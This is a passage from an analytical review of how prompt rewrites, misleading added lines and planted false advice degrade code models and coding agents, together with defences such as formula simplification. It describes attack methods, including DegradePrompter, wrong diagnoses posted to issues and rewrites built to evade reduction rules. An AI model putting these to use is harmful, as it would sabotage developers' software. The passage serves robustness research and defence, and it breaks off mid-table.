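In another problem, the task is to find the fewest increases of 1 needed so that every three consecutive numbers in a list include at least one that is k or more. For the list 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 and k = 4, the answer is 3. When the rewrite presented the numbers as priorities of project tasks, Claude 3.7 restated the condition correctly but then wrote a program that raised every number to 4, which takes 13 increases.

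### A recount of the scores

According to the paper's abstract, rewriting lowered accuracy by up to 42.1% and raised it by up to 35.3%. Neither figure is reliable, because the paper's overall results are inconsistent with its results by difficulty.

The percentages for the original problems imply that 33 were easy, 50 medium and 17 hard. Claude 3.7 solved 48.5% of the easy stories, 34.0% of the medium ones and 47.1% of the hard ones, or 41 of the 100 problems (16 + 17 + 8). The overall table gives 63.35%, which can't be the average of these three figures because it is higher than all of them.

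The results for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model offer a clue to the cause. On one variant it solved no problems at any difficulty, yet its overall score is 1.1%, so the overall column can't be the share of problems solved. It may be the share of individual tests passed, which would give credit to programs that pass only some tests. For the original prompts, though, the overall scores match the difficulty scores exactly. The published changes therefore seem to compare one measure before rewriting with a more generous one afterwards, which understates the harm done by the rewrites.

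These are the numbers of problems solved out of 100, recalculated from the scores by difficulty:

| Model | Original | Story | Game | Altered examples | Distracting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 94 | 94 | 85 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 41 | 35 | 38 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 88 | 81 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83 | 80 | 79 | 89 | 77 |
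| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 71 | 67 | 53 | 51 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59 | 61 | 55 | 68 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54 | 48 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 34 | 40 | 35 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 22 | 28 | 31 | 17 |

The recount removes most of the gains. In the overall table, eight of the nine models do better on stories than on the originals. In the recount, only Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 do, by two and three problems, which could easily be chance. Llama 3.1's 35-point gain on altered examples shrinks to 12 points. The remaining gain may be real, and curiously, Llama 3.1, which gained the most, also wrote the rewrites.

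Roh and colleagues also say that stories help with hard problems. Their best case is Llama 3.1, which went from solving one of 17 hard problems to solving five. On medium problems, it fell from six to two.

The table leaves out the domain shift because some of its scores look like copying errors. For both Gemini models and Claude 3.7, the medium and hard scores are identical to the ones for distracting constraints, and the easy score is the same as the overall score. Qwen's scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems. The other five models solved between 11 and 34 fewer problems after the domain shift, so it may be the most damaging of the five rewrites. But the tests may have caused some of these failures. Roh and colleagues suggest that one DeepSeek program may have failed because it kept the original variable names while the tests expected the new ones.

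Claude 3.7 lost more than half of its solved problems under every rewrite in the table, and no other model lost half under any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash started from a similar score and lost only one problem when the descriptions were rewritten as stories. The published examples show that Claude 3.7 made real mistakes, but the gap between these two strong models is so large that a fault in the set-up is also a serious possibility. On average, the other eight models solved 3 fewer problems as stories, 5 fewer as games, 4 fewer with altered examples and 14 fewer with distracting constraints.

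### Constraints and reversals that change the task

The 14-point drop is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks, because the added constraints appear to have changed the problems themselves. On Claude 3.7's scale, a score of 1 to 3 means the core task has changed, and 4 to 5 means major shifts in logic. The average score was 3.82, which falls between the two ranges.

One of the paper's sample constraints is that the input is a palindrome. Roh and colleagues call such additions logically inert, but they can change which programs are correct. If the task is to return the last letter of a word and every word is a palindrome, a program that returns the first letter is also correct, but it will fail the original tests. The pass rates don't show how many failures were of this kind.

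Two further variants deliberately reversed the task, for example by asking for passengers aged 60 or under instead of over 60. Reported scores fell by more than 50 points for several models, but the tests often still used the original answers. For passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the answer to the reversed question is 1. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote programs that returned 1, but these programs failed because the tests still used 2 as the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Coder's program passed because it still counted the passengers over 60. A low score here can mean that a model followed its instructions, so these results are not evidence about robustness.

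The remaining finding is that the story and game rewrites, which scored highest for preserving meaning, modestly reduced the performance of most early-2025 models and barely affected the strongest one.

### Stories that help

Rewriting a problem as a story can even raise a model's score if the story is designed to help. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) had a model choose one of eight types of algorithm for a problem, pick a genre to suit it and write a story with an overview, constraints and examples. They compared ten programs written from stories with ten from the original problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten was correct (pass@10). The average pass@10 of three commercial models rose from 45.7% to 50.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 48.7% to 56.4% on problems from the contest site CodeForces.

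This doesn't show that a change of form alone helps. The algorithm is chosen before the story is written, so the story can hint at the solution. The eight open models also used stories written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their LiveCodeBench average rose from 26.4% to 32.2% with Gemini's stories. With stories by open models, it was between 26.1% and 29.4%, on a slightly different set of problems. The ten programs also came from five different stories, with and without the original text. That variety makes it more likely that at least one of ten attempts works, even if the typical attempt is no better.

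Jang and colleagues also measured how often seven open models followed the instructions for writing a story. Llama 3.1 8B, which produced all the rewrites in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, had the lowest rate, at 36.7%. Jang and colleagues required a stricter format than the earlier study did, so this isn't an error rate for that study's rewrites. But it is a good reason to have people read rewrites by such a small model before blaming the code generator for failures.

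### Misleading lines after the task

An attacker can also leave the description unchanged and add misleading text. Hossen and Hei (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, automated this with an attack called DegradePrompter. It uses GPT-4 Turbo to add one to three lines of code or comments to a Python problem that look relevant but point away from the solution. The attacker makes one request per problem, needs no access to the target model's parameters, and can use the same altered prompt against any model.

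Hossen and Hei tested open and commercial models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per prompt. The relative drop in pass@1 ranged from about 12% to 34% for the open models and from 3% to 25% for the commercial ones. Adding a warning about misleading text to the prompt recovered part of the lost performance for most models.

They also tried a useful comparison. Instead of lines written for the problem, they added a snippet at random from a fixed list, such as an unused variable or an empty list. Here are the HumanEval pass rates for seven of the models:

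| Model | Original | Random snippet | Lines by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3% | 82.9% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8% | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Phind 34B | 73.4% | 70.2% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 40.1% | 29.8% | 29.9% |
| OctoCoder 15B | 38.0% | 17.8% | 25.8% |

Random snippets had no effect on Claude 3 Sonnet, while the tailored lines reduced the number of correct programs it wrote by about a quarter, so the content of those lines must have done the harm. Except on MBPP, random snippets harmed CodeLlama and OctoCoder at least as much as the tailored lines did, so stray code of any kind seems enough to make these weaker models fail. On MBPP, the tailored lines lowered CodeLlama's score by 25.2%, compared with 12.1% for random snippets, and OctoCoder's by 22.4%, compared with 18.6%.

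GPT-4o lost 2.7% of its score on HumanEval but 13.9% on MBPP. MBPP's descriptions are much shorter, so three added lines make up more of the prompt, and there is less other text to contradict them. All of these models are old, so the results on coding agents below are a better guide to how bad advice affects the models of 2026.

An added line can read as either advice or a requirement. For example, a comment under the task that mentions sorting the list could be a hint about method or part of the specification. A programmer who treats it as part of the specification may write code that fails the original tests although it does what the prompt asked. Hossen and Hei guarded against this by limiting the embedding distance between the altered prompt and the original.

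### What an embedding distance measures

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If u and v are the embeddings of two prompts, the cosine distance between them is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of u as an arrow in space. The distance is 0 if the two arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Hossen and Hei allowed distances of up to 0.1 on HumanEval and 0.2 on MBPP. The actual averages were 0.036 and 0.04, which they take as a sign of high similarity to the original prompts.

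Those averages are small mainly because the additions are short, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an embedding is just the average of one arrow per token, and an attacker adds 30 tokens to a prompt of 100. Suppose also that the new tokens have nothing to do with the old ones, so that their average arrow is equally long but at right angles to the original. The distance between the old prompt and the new one is then

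1 − 100 / √(100² + 30²) ≈ 0.042

So even text on an unrelated subject could produce a distance of about 0.04. If the original prompt had 300 tokens, the same addition would produce a distance of 0.005. Real embedding networks are more complicated, since each token affects the numbers for the others, but a short addition to a long text will usually move the embedding very little, whatever its subject.

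A line that reverses the task may move the prompt even less, because it will use the same vocabulary as the rest of the prompt. A faithful retelling as a story may end up far from the original because it adds words like "dragon" and "merchant". A threshold on distance could therefore accept a changed task and reject an unchanged one.

The threshold is useful for keeping the altered prompt looking like the original. Before using it to test whether the meaning is preserved, researchers should measure the distances for edits that certainly change the task, such as replacing "ascending" with "descending", and see whether the threshold rejects them. A more direct check is to show someone only the altered prompt and ask what the program should return for a few inputs.

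### Rewording the issues given to coding agents

Coding agents usually work from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and can also consult the project's code. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for these agents, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests that a correct fix must pass. Several studies from 2026 altered the text of these issues, and their results suggest that rewording alone makes little difference.

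Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had one language model reword and reorder each issue, a second model check that no requirement was missing, and an engineer review the results. They ran the agents on three versions and averaged the scores. GPT-5.1 solved 44.6% of the issues both before and after rewording, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% both times. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 72.8% to 70.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but it needed a third more actions per issue after rewording.

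The agents may have already known the issues, and a model that remembers a fix may produce it however the issue is worded. Chen, Yang and colleagues found signs that each model they examined had seen more than 65% of the tasks. They therefore tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after its release, altering both the issue text and the project's code. The model solved 19 issues (17.27%) both with and without the changes. With so few successes, the test could have missed a small effect, but it provides no evidence that rewording does more harm on unfamiliar issues.

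Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, separated the style of an issue from its content. They studied 718 requests that real users had made to coding agents, most of them short and casual, and then had GPT-5.4 rewrite 381 benchmark issues in the same style. (*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier study, also turned issues into user-style requests, but Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop.)

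Style made little difference when the rewritten description kept all of the information. Across four DeepSeek and MiMo models, the average change was zero for bug fixes and a loss of 1.8 percentage points for new features, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. Each model ran three times under each condition, so chance affects these comparisons less than most.

Leaving information out did much more damage. Real users often state only the problem, and when Kim and colleagues cut the issues down to match, all seven models in their main test did worse, by 6.4 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other extras from bug reports lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Then removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points.

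These shortened issues are not meaning-preserving rewrites. If an issue reports only that a server crashes on empty input, it leaves open whether the server should return an error or an empty result, but the tests pass only with the behaviour the project's developers chose. Deleting the sentence on desired behaviour is still useful to an attacker, because it leaves an ordinary-looking bug report with nothing false in it.

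### Bad advice for coding agents

False suggestions can do more harm than either rewording or omission. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an issue, the project's code and the correct fix, and had it write a plausible suggestion that pointed to the wrong file, cause or change. The suggestion was worded as an opinion, along the lines of "I think the issue is in...", so the original task still stood. On SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, the agents solved these shares of the issues:

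| Model | Verified, original | Verified, bad advice | Pro, original | Pro, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 37.2% |

The two strongest models on the original Verified issues had the largest drops there, at 14.5 and 16.5 points, so greater ability didn't protect them. The comparison between companies is rough because Wu and colleagues ran Claude and GPT on only a sample of the issues.

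On SWE-bench Verified, the bad advice replaced any diagnosis or proposed fix from the original reporter, so some of the drop might come from losing good advice. When the agent's instructions named the false suggestion, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash came within 1.3% of their original scores. For these two models, the false suggestion therefore explains nearly all of the loss. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed 7.9% below its original score, which leaves the cause of its loss less clear.

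Being able to run the code gives agents some protection. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents always to follow the false suggestion, the agents still solved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the Verified issues by running tests and correcting themselves.

The attacker in this experiment had seen the correct fix, which makes it easier to write a convincing wrong one. Someone who planted the bug would have the same advantage. Most people who comment on a public issue don't know the fix, but they can post a wrong diagnosis without arousing suspicion because honest users often post them too.

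## Why a change of form changes the program

There are at least five possible reasons why a code generator solves a task in one form and fails it in another. Several could be at work in the same prompt, but each predicts a different pattern of failures:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model copies the formula's surface into the program | Harm when the wanted quantity no longer stands alone, with wrong answers that match the formula as written |
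| Familiar wording retrieves a remembered solution | Little harm on tasks newer than the model |
| A small early change redirects the rest of the answer | Tasks change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with little effect on the average |
| The model leans on meaningful names | Harm from renaming, even on new tasks |
| The model reads an odd form as a hint | Less harm once the prompt says the form means nothing |

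### Copying the formula

Copying best explains GPT-4o's failure on x + b = a^b + b, where the program set x equal to the whole right side. It also fits the good results that Sarker and colleagues found on translation prompts, where copying the formula usually gives a correct program.

Copying the rewritten condition symbol for symbol can't explain GPT-4o's other published failure, on the prompt about two arrays, because the resulting program would have worked on ordinary inputs. The model must have done something else with the formula.

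GPT-4 apparently made its sign error with the quadratic equation by copying −c from the prompt into a discriminant it had to supply from memory.

An experimenter could measure how common copying is by working out what a literal copy of each rewritten formula would compute. If most of the wrong programs give those answers, copying is the main cause of the errors.

### Remembered solutions

Code models can reproduce functions from memory. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a version of the open model OLMo-3-32B completed a function about speeding. The completed function behaved exactly like the original and used the same thresholds of 60 and 80 and the same allowance of 5 on a birthday, arbitrary numbers that a model could hardly deduce.

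If familiar wording triggers this kind of recall, rewriting should do more harm on old tasks than on new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues provide the best test of this, and they first checked what four models could recall about the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Experts revealed each issue to the model a piece at a time, without giving it access to the project's code, and checked its answers for details that the prompt had not yet mentioned. Every model could recall part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the issues.

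Chen, Yang and colleagues then disguised the projects by renaming files, functions and classes (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without changing its behavior. Together with reworded issues, these changes lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming lowered them more than any other single change. Rewording the issues alone had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate did not fall under all these changes together when it was tested on issues from after its release.

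Memorization would produce this pattern, although names in the code seem to trigger recall more than the wording of the request does. The result for new issues is weak evidence because the model solved so few of them.

Other studies infer memorization only from the drop in accuracy, which is weaker evidence. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asked models to predict the output of code in its original form and in a version with the same logic but different syntax, inputs and outputs. Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 50.8% correct to 42.0%. The rewritten code might be harder to follow, and making the same comparison on code newer than the model would help rule that out.

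*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) treats sensitivity to altered prompts as a sign of possible memorization, so its scores can't be evidence that memorization causes the sensitivity. Most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing benchmarks, but sensitivity was higher on MBPP. This may be because MBPP's problems require more specific knowledge, as the paper suggests, or because its descriptions are short.

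### Sentence structure as a cue

A model can also learn to link a sentence's grammatical pattern to a subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this by training OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements of fact. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a book's genre, always came in the same grammatical pattern. They then presented the facts in patterns that had been used for other subjects.

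The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, although the new sentences still stated a neutral connection between the same two things. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the expected answer 93% of the time. For example, "Where is Paris undefined?" can still produce "France". Accuracy fell less, to 84%, with paraphrases that changed the pattern without borrowing another subject's.

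Models can learn to link a subject to a pattern when the training data contains such links, and neither a larger model nor instruction training removed the effect. But Shaib and colleagues built their data to tie each subject to one pattern, and ordinary training data is more varied.

Shaib and colleagues' evidence from existing models is weaker. They had GPT-4o judge whether short messages were positive or negative, and called a pattern "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with the exact wording and "cross-domain" if it did not. On prompts with synonyms, its accuracy was 69% for in-domain patterns and 36% for cross-domain ones. This way of sorting the patterns creates part of the gap, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail again after a synonym replaces a word, whatever the cause. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data in question, and they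 tested no reasoning models.

Programming tasks also have recognisable patterns. Contest problems often begin with "Given an array" and end by stating what to return. A request written as a story might lead a model to write a different sort of program, but these experiments used facts and classification tasks, so they don't show how often this happens with code.

### An early change of direction

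Since even a rounding difference can send two runs of the same prompt in different directions, a reworded prompt can easily do the same.

This explains why results change, but not why they get worse. If a rewrite only made the model choose again at random among the answers it might have given anyway, about as many tasks would go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the average score would stay the same. That is roughly what happened with GPT-5.1, whose score stayed the same when issues were reworded. But GPT-4's score fell with every added formula rewrite, so those rewrites must have made wrong answers more likely.

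In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (April 2026), Liu, Song and colleagues tried to find where an answer changes direction. They used 210 hard Python problems from the MHPP benchmark and 298 tasks from BigCodeBench, which are more practical. The models either wrote the program directly or wrote their reasoning as pseudocode first. The main comparison covers two small open models, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

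Writing pseudocode didn't reliably help even when the descriptions were intact. At temperature 0.5, it raised DeepSeek's pass@1 on BigCodeBench from 7.4% to 10.4% but lowered it on MHPP from 25.2% to 21.4%. Qwen's score on MHPP rose slightly, from 26.2% to 27.6%. CodeLlama 13B's score fell from 17.1% to 8.1%, after which the researchers left the CodeLlama models out of the remaining tests. The score of GPT-5 mini, which they tested only on intact descriptions, fell from 55.2% to 49.0%.

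They then applied seven kinds of edit to the descriptions. The table gives the average size of the relative change in pass rate, counting rises as well as falls:

| Edit | Program written directly | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Synonyms inserted | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Synonyms substituted | 16.3% | about 8% |
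| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Translation and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(The paper prints "8028" for substituted synonyms with pseudocode, which seems to be missing a decimal point.)

The overall averages are almost equal, at 12.7% without pseudocode and 13.4% with it. Pseudocode seems to help with synonyms and rephrasing but to hurt when the prompt contains spelling or grammar errors. Liu, Song and colleagues suggest that a model writing code directly depends on individual words, while one that reasons first depends more on grammar to keep its reasoning coherent.

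Chance could account for much of the table, because two runs of an unchanged prompt would also differ. DeepSeek solved 53 of the 210 MHPP problems on its first attempt. If every problem had the same one-in-four chance of success, two identical runs would differ by about seven problems on average, or 13% of the 53 solved. The real figure must be lower because some problems are much easier than others, but the study did not rerun unchanged prompts to measure how much lower.

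The paper's main example has the same weakness. The task is to order jobs by their arrival times and lengths, picking the shortest whenever several are waiting. From the original description, Qwen wrote a program that sorts all the jobs by length and ignores their arrival times. After random capitals were added to the description, it wrote one that tracks time and chooses among the jobs that have arrived. The second plan is better, but the program as printed never removes a finished job from its list, so it never stops. Neither program works, and although the reasoning changed, it might also have changed if the original prompt had been run again.

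### Where the model commits itself

Liu, Song and colleagues marked three "anchors" where an answer commits to a solution:

- the first mention, in the reasoning, of a name that the program later uses at least twice
- the point where reasoning ends and code begins
- the first structural keyword in the code, such as `def`, `for` or `if`

They compared these points with the first sharp rise in the model's uncertainty. One of their measures of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if one token has probability 1, and it is 1 if two tokens each have probability ½.

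When models wrote code directly, the first rise usually came within the first tenth of the output. With pseudocode, the rises were more spread out, but many fell near the start of the code and its first structural keyword. These two points are often only a few tokens apart because a Python function begins with `def`.

None of the seven edits significantly changed where uncertainty rose relative to the anchors. Liu, Song and colleagues see this as a sign that the anchors are stable reference points. But it also means uncertainty rises in the same places with or without an edit, so the rises don't show where an edit takes effect.

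The researchers also describe three ways in which edits changed the reasoning:

- **Lengthening:** the model repeats itself or adds steps before it starts the code.
- **Branching:** it mixes incompatible ideas about the task, and the program inherits the contradiction.
- **Simplification:** it skips steps and settles on a solution early.

Longer or more branched reasoning mostly turned successes into failures, while simpler reasoning hurt in some cases and helped in others. The link between these changes and whether the program worked was statistically significant but very weak, at 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1.

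Early uncertainty is also a poor predictor of failure. Liu, Song and colleagues measured uncertainty over the first 30–40% of each answer and scored how well it predicted failure using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure shows more uncertainty than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper's text reports about 0.55 to 0.60, but its table gives 0.43 to 0.48, which would mean that failed answers began with slightly less uncertainty than successful ones. The paper's correlations agree with the table, though none is statistically significant. Combining several signals raised the score to 0.66–0.69. If an early change of direction causes a failure, uncertainty is usually not unusually high when the change happens.

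A program can be wrong even when the model's plan is correct. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Claude 3.7 restated one problem correctly and then wrote a program that didn't follow the restatement.

### Names that carry information

A reader can tell from a name such as `total_price` what a number is for, but a computer would treat the name the same as `x7`. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, measured how much models depend on such names. Their benchmark, TF-Bench, contains 188 functions from the standard library of the programming language Haskell. The model is given a function's code and the types of the functions it calls, and must work out the function's input and return types.

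In a second version, He, Yang and colleagues replaced the names with codes. For example, `ord`, which turns a character into a number, has the type `Char -> Int`, and this might become `f1 :: T1 -> T2`. The logic is the same, and everything needed for the answer is still in the prompt. These are some of the results, all for models released by August 2025:

| Model | Original names | Coded names |
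|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.4% | 55.9% |
| o3 | 81.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 38.1% |

GPT-5 and its smallest version scored less than a point apart with the original names and 11 points apart without them, so meaningful names can evidently make models of very different ability score about the same.

He and colleagues also tried each kind of renaming separately on three older models. Replacing type names such as `Int` did the most harm, followed by function names. Replacing type variables, which were already meaningless letters such as `a`, did much less. So the harm comes mainly from losing informative words.

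But a model may also recognise a function by name and recall its type without working it out, since Haskell's standard library is decades old. TF-Bench can't distinguish this recall from real use of the names' meaning. Repeating the test on newly written functions would distinguish the two.

The disguised software projects suggest that names matter in both ways. Familiar names probably help agents recall old fixes, and sensible names probably help them find their way around any code. On new issues, the disguise didn't lower GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate, but it raised the cost of solving them. On SWE-bench Verified, more than 80% of the agents' additional actions went into exploring the project.

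### Odd wording as a hint

People usually have a reason for choosing an unusual form. Sarker and colleagues allow rewrites that multiply a formula by one, which preserves its meaning. But in C, where 7 / 2 gives 3, programmers often write 7 * 1.0 / 2 to get 3.5. It is therefore sensible for a model to switch to decimal arithmetic when a prompt contains a needless "× 1.0", since the writer probably wants a decimal result. The program would still fail a test if the reference solution uses whole numbers.

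This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o's error on x + b = a^b + b. No sensible reading of that equation makes x equal to a^b + b, even if someone might wonder why the writer added b to both sides.

An experimenter can test for hint-reading by telling the model that the odd form has no significance. Liu, Song and colleagues did something similar, telling the model in a note that the description might contain typos, synonyms or paraphrases and that it should infer the intended behaviour. Results became steadier overall, but the note also raised Qwen's pass@1 on *unedited* MHPP problems from 26.2% to 32.4% when Qwen wrote code directly. Those prompts had no odd wording to excuse, so the note must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model read more carefully. A better test would compare the note with an equally long instruction just to read carefully.

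### Why reasoning seems to help more with formulas

Reasoning appears to protect models against formula rewrites, since o4-mini lost very little under the strongest attack. But English edits changed the results of DeepSeek and Qwen by almost the same amount on average whether or not the models wrote pseudocode. The kind of edit may partly explain this difference. A model can calculate its way back from a rewritten formula to the familiar equation in small steps, then check the result by substituting numbers. It has no such procedure for a misspelled or ambiguous sentence, and if it misreads the sentence at the start, further reasoning builds on the mistake.

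The two results also come from different kinds of reasoning. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason before it answers, whereas DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder are small models that followed an instruction to write pseudocode. Prompting alone also gave only modest protection against formula rewrites, as telling GPT-4o to work step by step raised its average robustness degree by less than four points. Much of the apparent difference between formulas and English may therefore come from the difference between trained and prompted reasoning.

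Comparisons of closely related models support this, though they involve reading code instead of writing it. In *RepoReasoner*, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 8.8 points lower on rewritten code than on the original, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 3.0 points lower. The reasoning-trained model did worse than Qwen-2.5-14B on the original code and slightly better on the rewritten code.

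He and colleagues tested each model with reasoning on and off. With coded names, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 30.3% to 51.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46.8% to 55.9% and a large Qwen3 model from 35.6% to 44.2%. All three gained fewer points with the original names, which He and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning improves real understanding of programs. However, the models had less room to improve with the original names. Measured by the share of errors removed, reasoning helped Claude and Qwen more with the original names (22% and 32%) than with the coded ones (17% and 13%). Only Gemini benefited more with the coded names (30%, compared with 24%).

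Trained reasoning therefore seems to make models better at these tasks in general, but only sometimes less dependent on familiar forms. To find out whether formulas are a special case, researchers could test one current model with reasoning on and off, using formula rewrites, English edits and repeated runs of the original prompts. If reasoning reduces the losses from both kinds of change about equally, the mixed results for English came from the small models and the pseudocode. If it helps only with formulas, that is probably because the model can undo those rewrites by calculation.

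## Defences and their limits

A model that can convert a rewritten formula back to its familiar form needs little protection against such rewrites. For weaker models, an ordinary program can do the algebra before the model receives the prompt. No comparable procedure exists for English, so defences against rewording have to warn the model, clean up the prompt, compare several generated programs, ask the user questions, retrain the model or test its code.

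### Formula reduction

Sarker and colleagues simplify each formula by fixed rules, nine for equations and seven for expressions, and leave the English text alone. For an equation, the procedure is:

1. Move everything to the left side, so that E₁ = E₂ becomes E₁ − E₂ = 0.
2. Cancel any term that appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.
3. Remove any number or coefficient that multiplies or divides every term.
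4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The repetition always ends because every cancellation shortens the formula. For x + b = a^b + b, step 1 gives x + b − a^b − b = 0, and cancelling b gives x − a^b = 0.

The procedure turns both the original formula, x = a^b, and its rewritten version into x − a^b = 0, so the model gets the same formula from both prompts. The model still has to move a^b back to the other side.

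The procedure can also undo several rewrites in a row. Here it simplifies the linear equation that was three rewrites away from a × x + b = 0:

| Step | Formula |
|---|---|
| Start | (a × x + a + b) × b − 5 = a × b − 5 |
| Move everything to the left | (a × x + a + b) × b − 5 − a × b + 5 = 0 |
| Cancel the fives | (a × x + a + b) × b − a × b = 0 |
| Remove the factor b | a × x + a + b − a = 0 |
| Cancel a | a × x + b = 0 |

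Simplifying the formulas raised the average robustness degree from 54.05% to 74.42%. The gains ranged from 10.63 to 37.55 percentage points, depending on the model and prompting method. Simplification also recovered o4-mini's small loss under the strongest attack. It requires no extra model requests, so it adds almost no overhead.

Most of the remaining failures have little to do with rewriting, because the models scored about as well on the simplified formulas as on the originals. GPT-4o did 2.73% better and CodeLlama 5.1% better, while some other models did slightly worse. One possible reason is that a model can copy x = a^b straight into a program, but not x − a^b = 0.

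Simplifying can also change the meaning of a prompt that isn't an attack. Removing a from a × (x − 2) = 0 leaves only the solution x = 2, but if a is 0, every x is a solution. Removing "× 1.0" from a formula meant for C may delete a hint that the writer wants floating-point arithmetic.

### Rewrites that the rules miss

The experiment was an easy test for the defence, because the reduction rules largely reverse the attack's rules. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose rewrites that those reduction rules can't reverse.

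One way is to multiply both sides of x = a^b by a + b and expand the result:

a × x + b × x = a × a^b + b × a^b

No single coefficient multiplies all four terms, so the rules printed in the paper can't simplify this equation back to the original. Another way is to use an identity from trigonometry. Since sin²t + cos²t = 1 for every t, the attacker can write

x = a^b × (sin²b + cos²b)

None of the printed rules covers sines. If a model copies this formula into C, rounding may even make the answer wrong. If the bracket comes out slightly below 1, the program computes 15.999… instead of 16, and C cuts this to 15 when it stores the result as a whole number.

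A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or SymPy, should do better because it manipulates formulas symbolically and has many more rules. It can replace sin²b + cos²b with 1 and factor the expanded equation into (a + b)(x − a^b) = 0. It can always determine whether two polynomials are equal by multiplying out the brackets, collecting like terms and comparing the results.

### Richardson's theorem

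No system can decide, for every pair of formulas that include functions such as sine, whether the two are equal. Daniel Richardson proved a result of this kind in 1968. It covers expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and absolute value, with functions allowed inside other functions. No procedure can correctly decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. Two expressions are equal when their difference is always zero, so no procedure can decide equality for every pair either.

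A modern version of the proof starts from a different problem that no procedure can solve:

1. No procedure can decide, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether some whole numbers make it zero.
2. sin(πn) is zero exactly when n is a whole number, so an expression with sines can pick out the whole numbers among the real ones.
3. With some work, this makes it possible to build, from any such polynomial, a function f(x) that drops below zero somewhere exactly when the polynomial has a whole-number solution.
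4. The expression |f(x)| − f(x) is zero everywhere exactly when f never drops below zero. A procedure that could always recognise zero would therefore solve the problem in step 1, which is impossible.

The theorem also covers the formulas that Sarker and colleagues allow. Their grammar can express the absolute value of E as (E^2)^0.5, and later versions of the theorem don't need π or the exponential function. No reduction procedure can always bring equal expressions in this grammar to the same form, because it could then decide equality, which the theorem rules out.

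In practice, a defence will usually fail long before it reaches this limit. The attacker has to know that the new formula is equivalent to the original, so they will probably start from a known identity. The defender can add any known identity to the rules, but has to guess which ones an attacker will use.

### Warning the model

Hossen and Hei, whose DegradePrompter attack adds misleading lines to a problem, tested a warning as a defence. They told the model that the problem might contain misleading code or statements, and that it should ignore these and solve only the problem in the docstring. The table shows how much of the lost pass@1 the warning restored, with 100% meaning a full recovery:

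| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Phind 34B | 102.4% | 50.4% |
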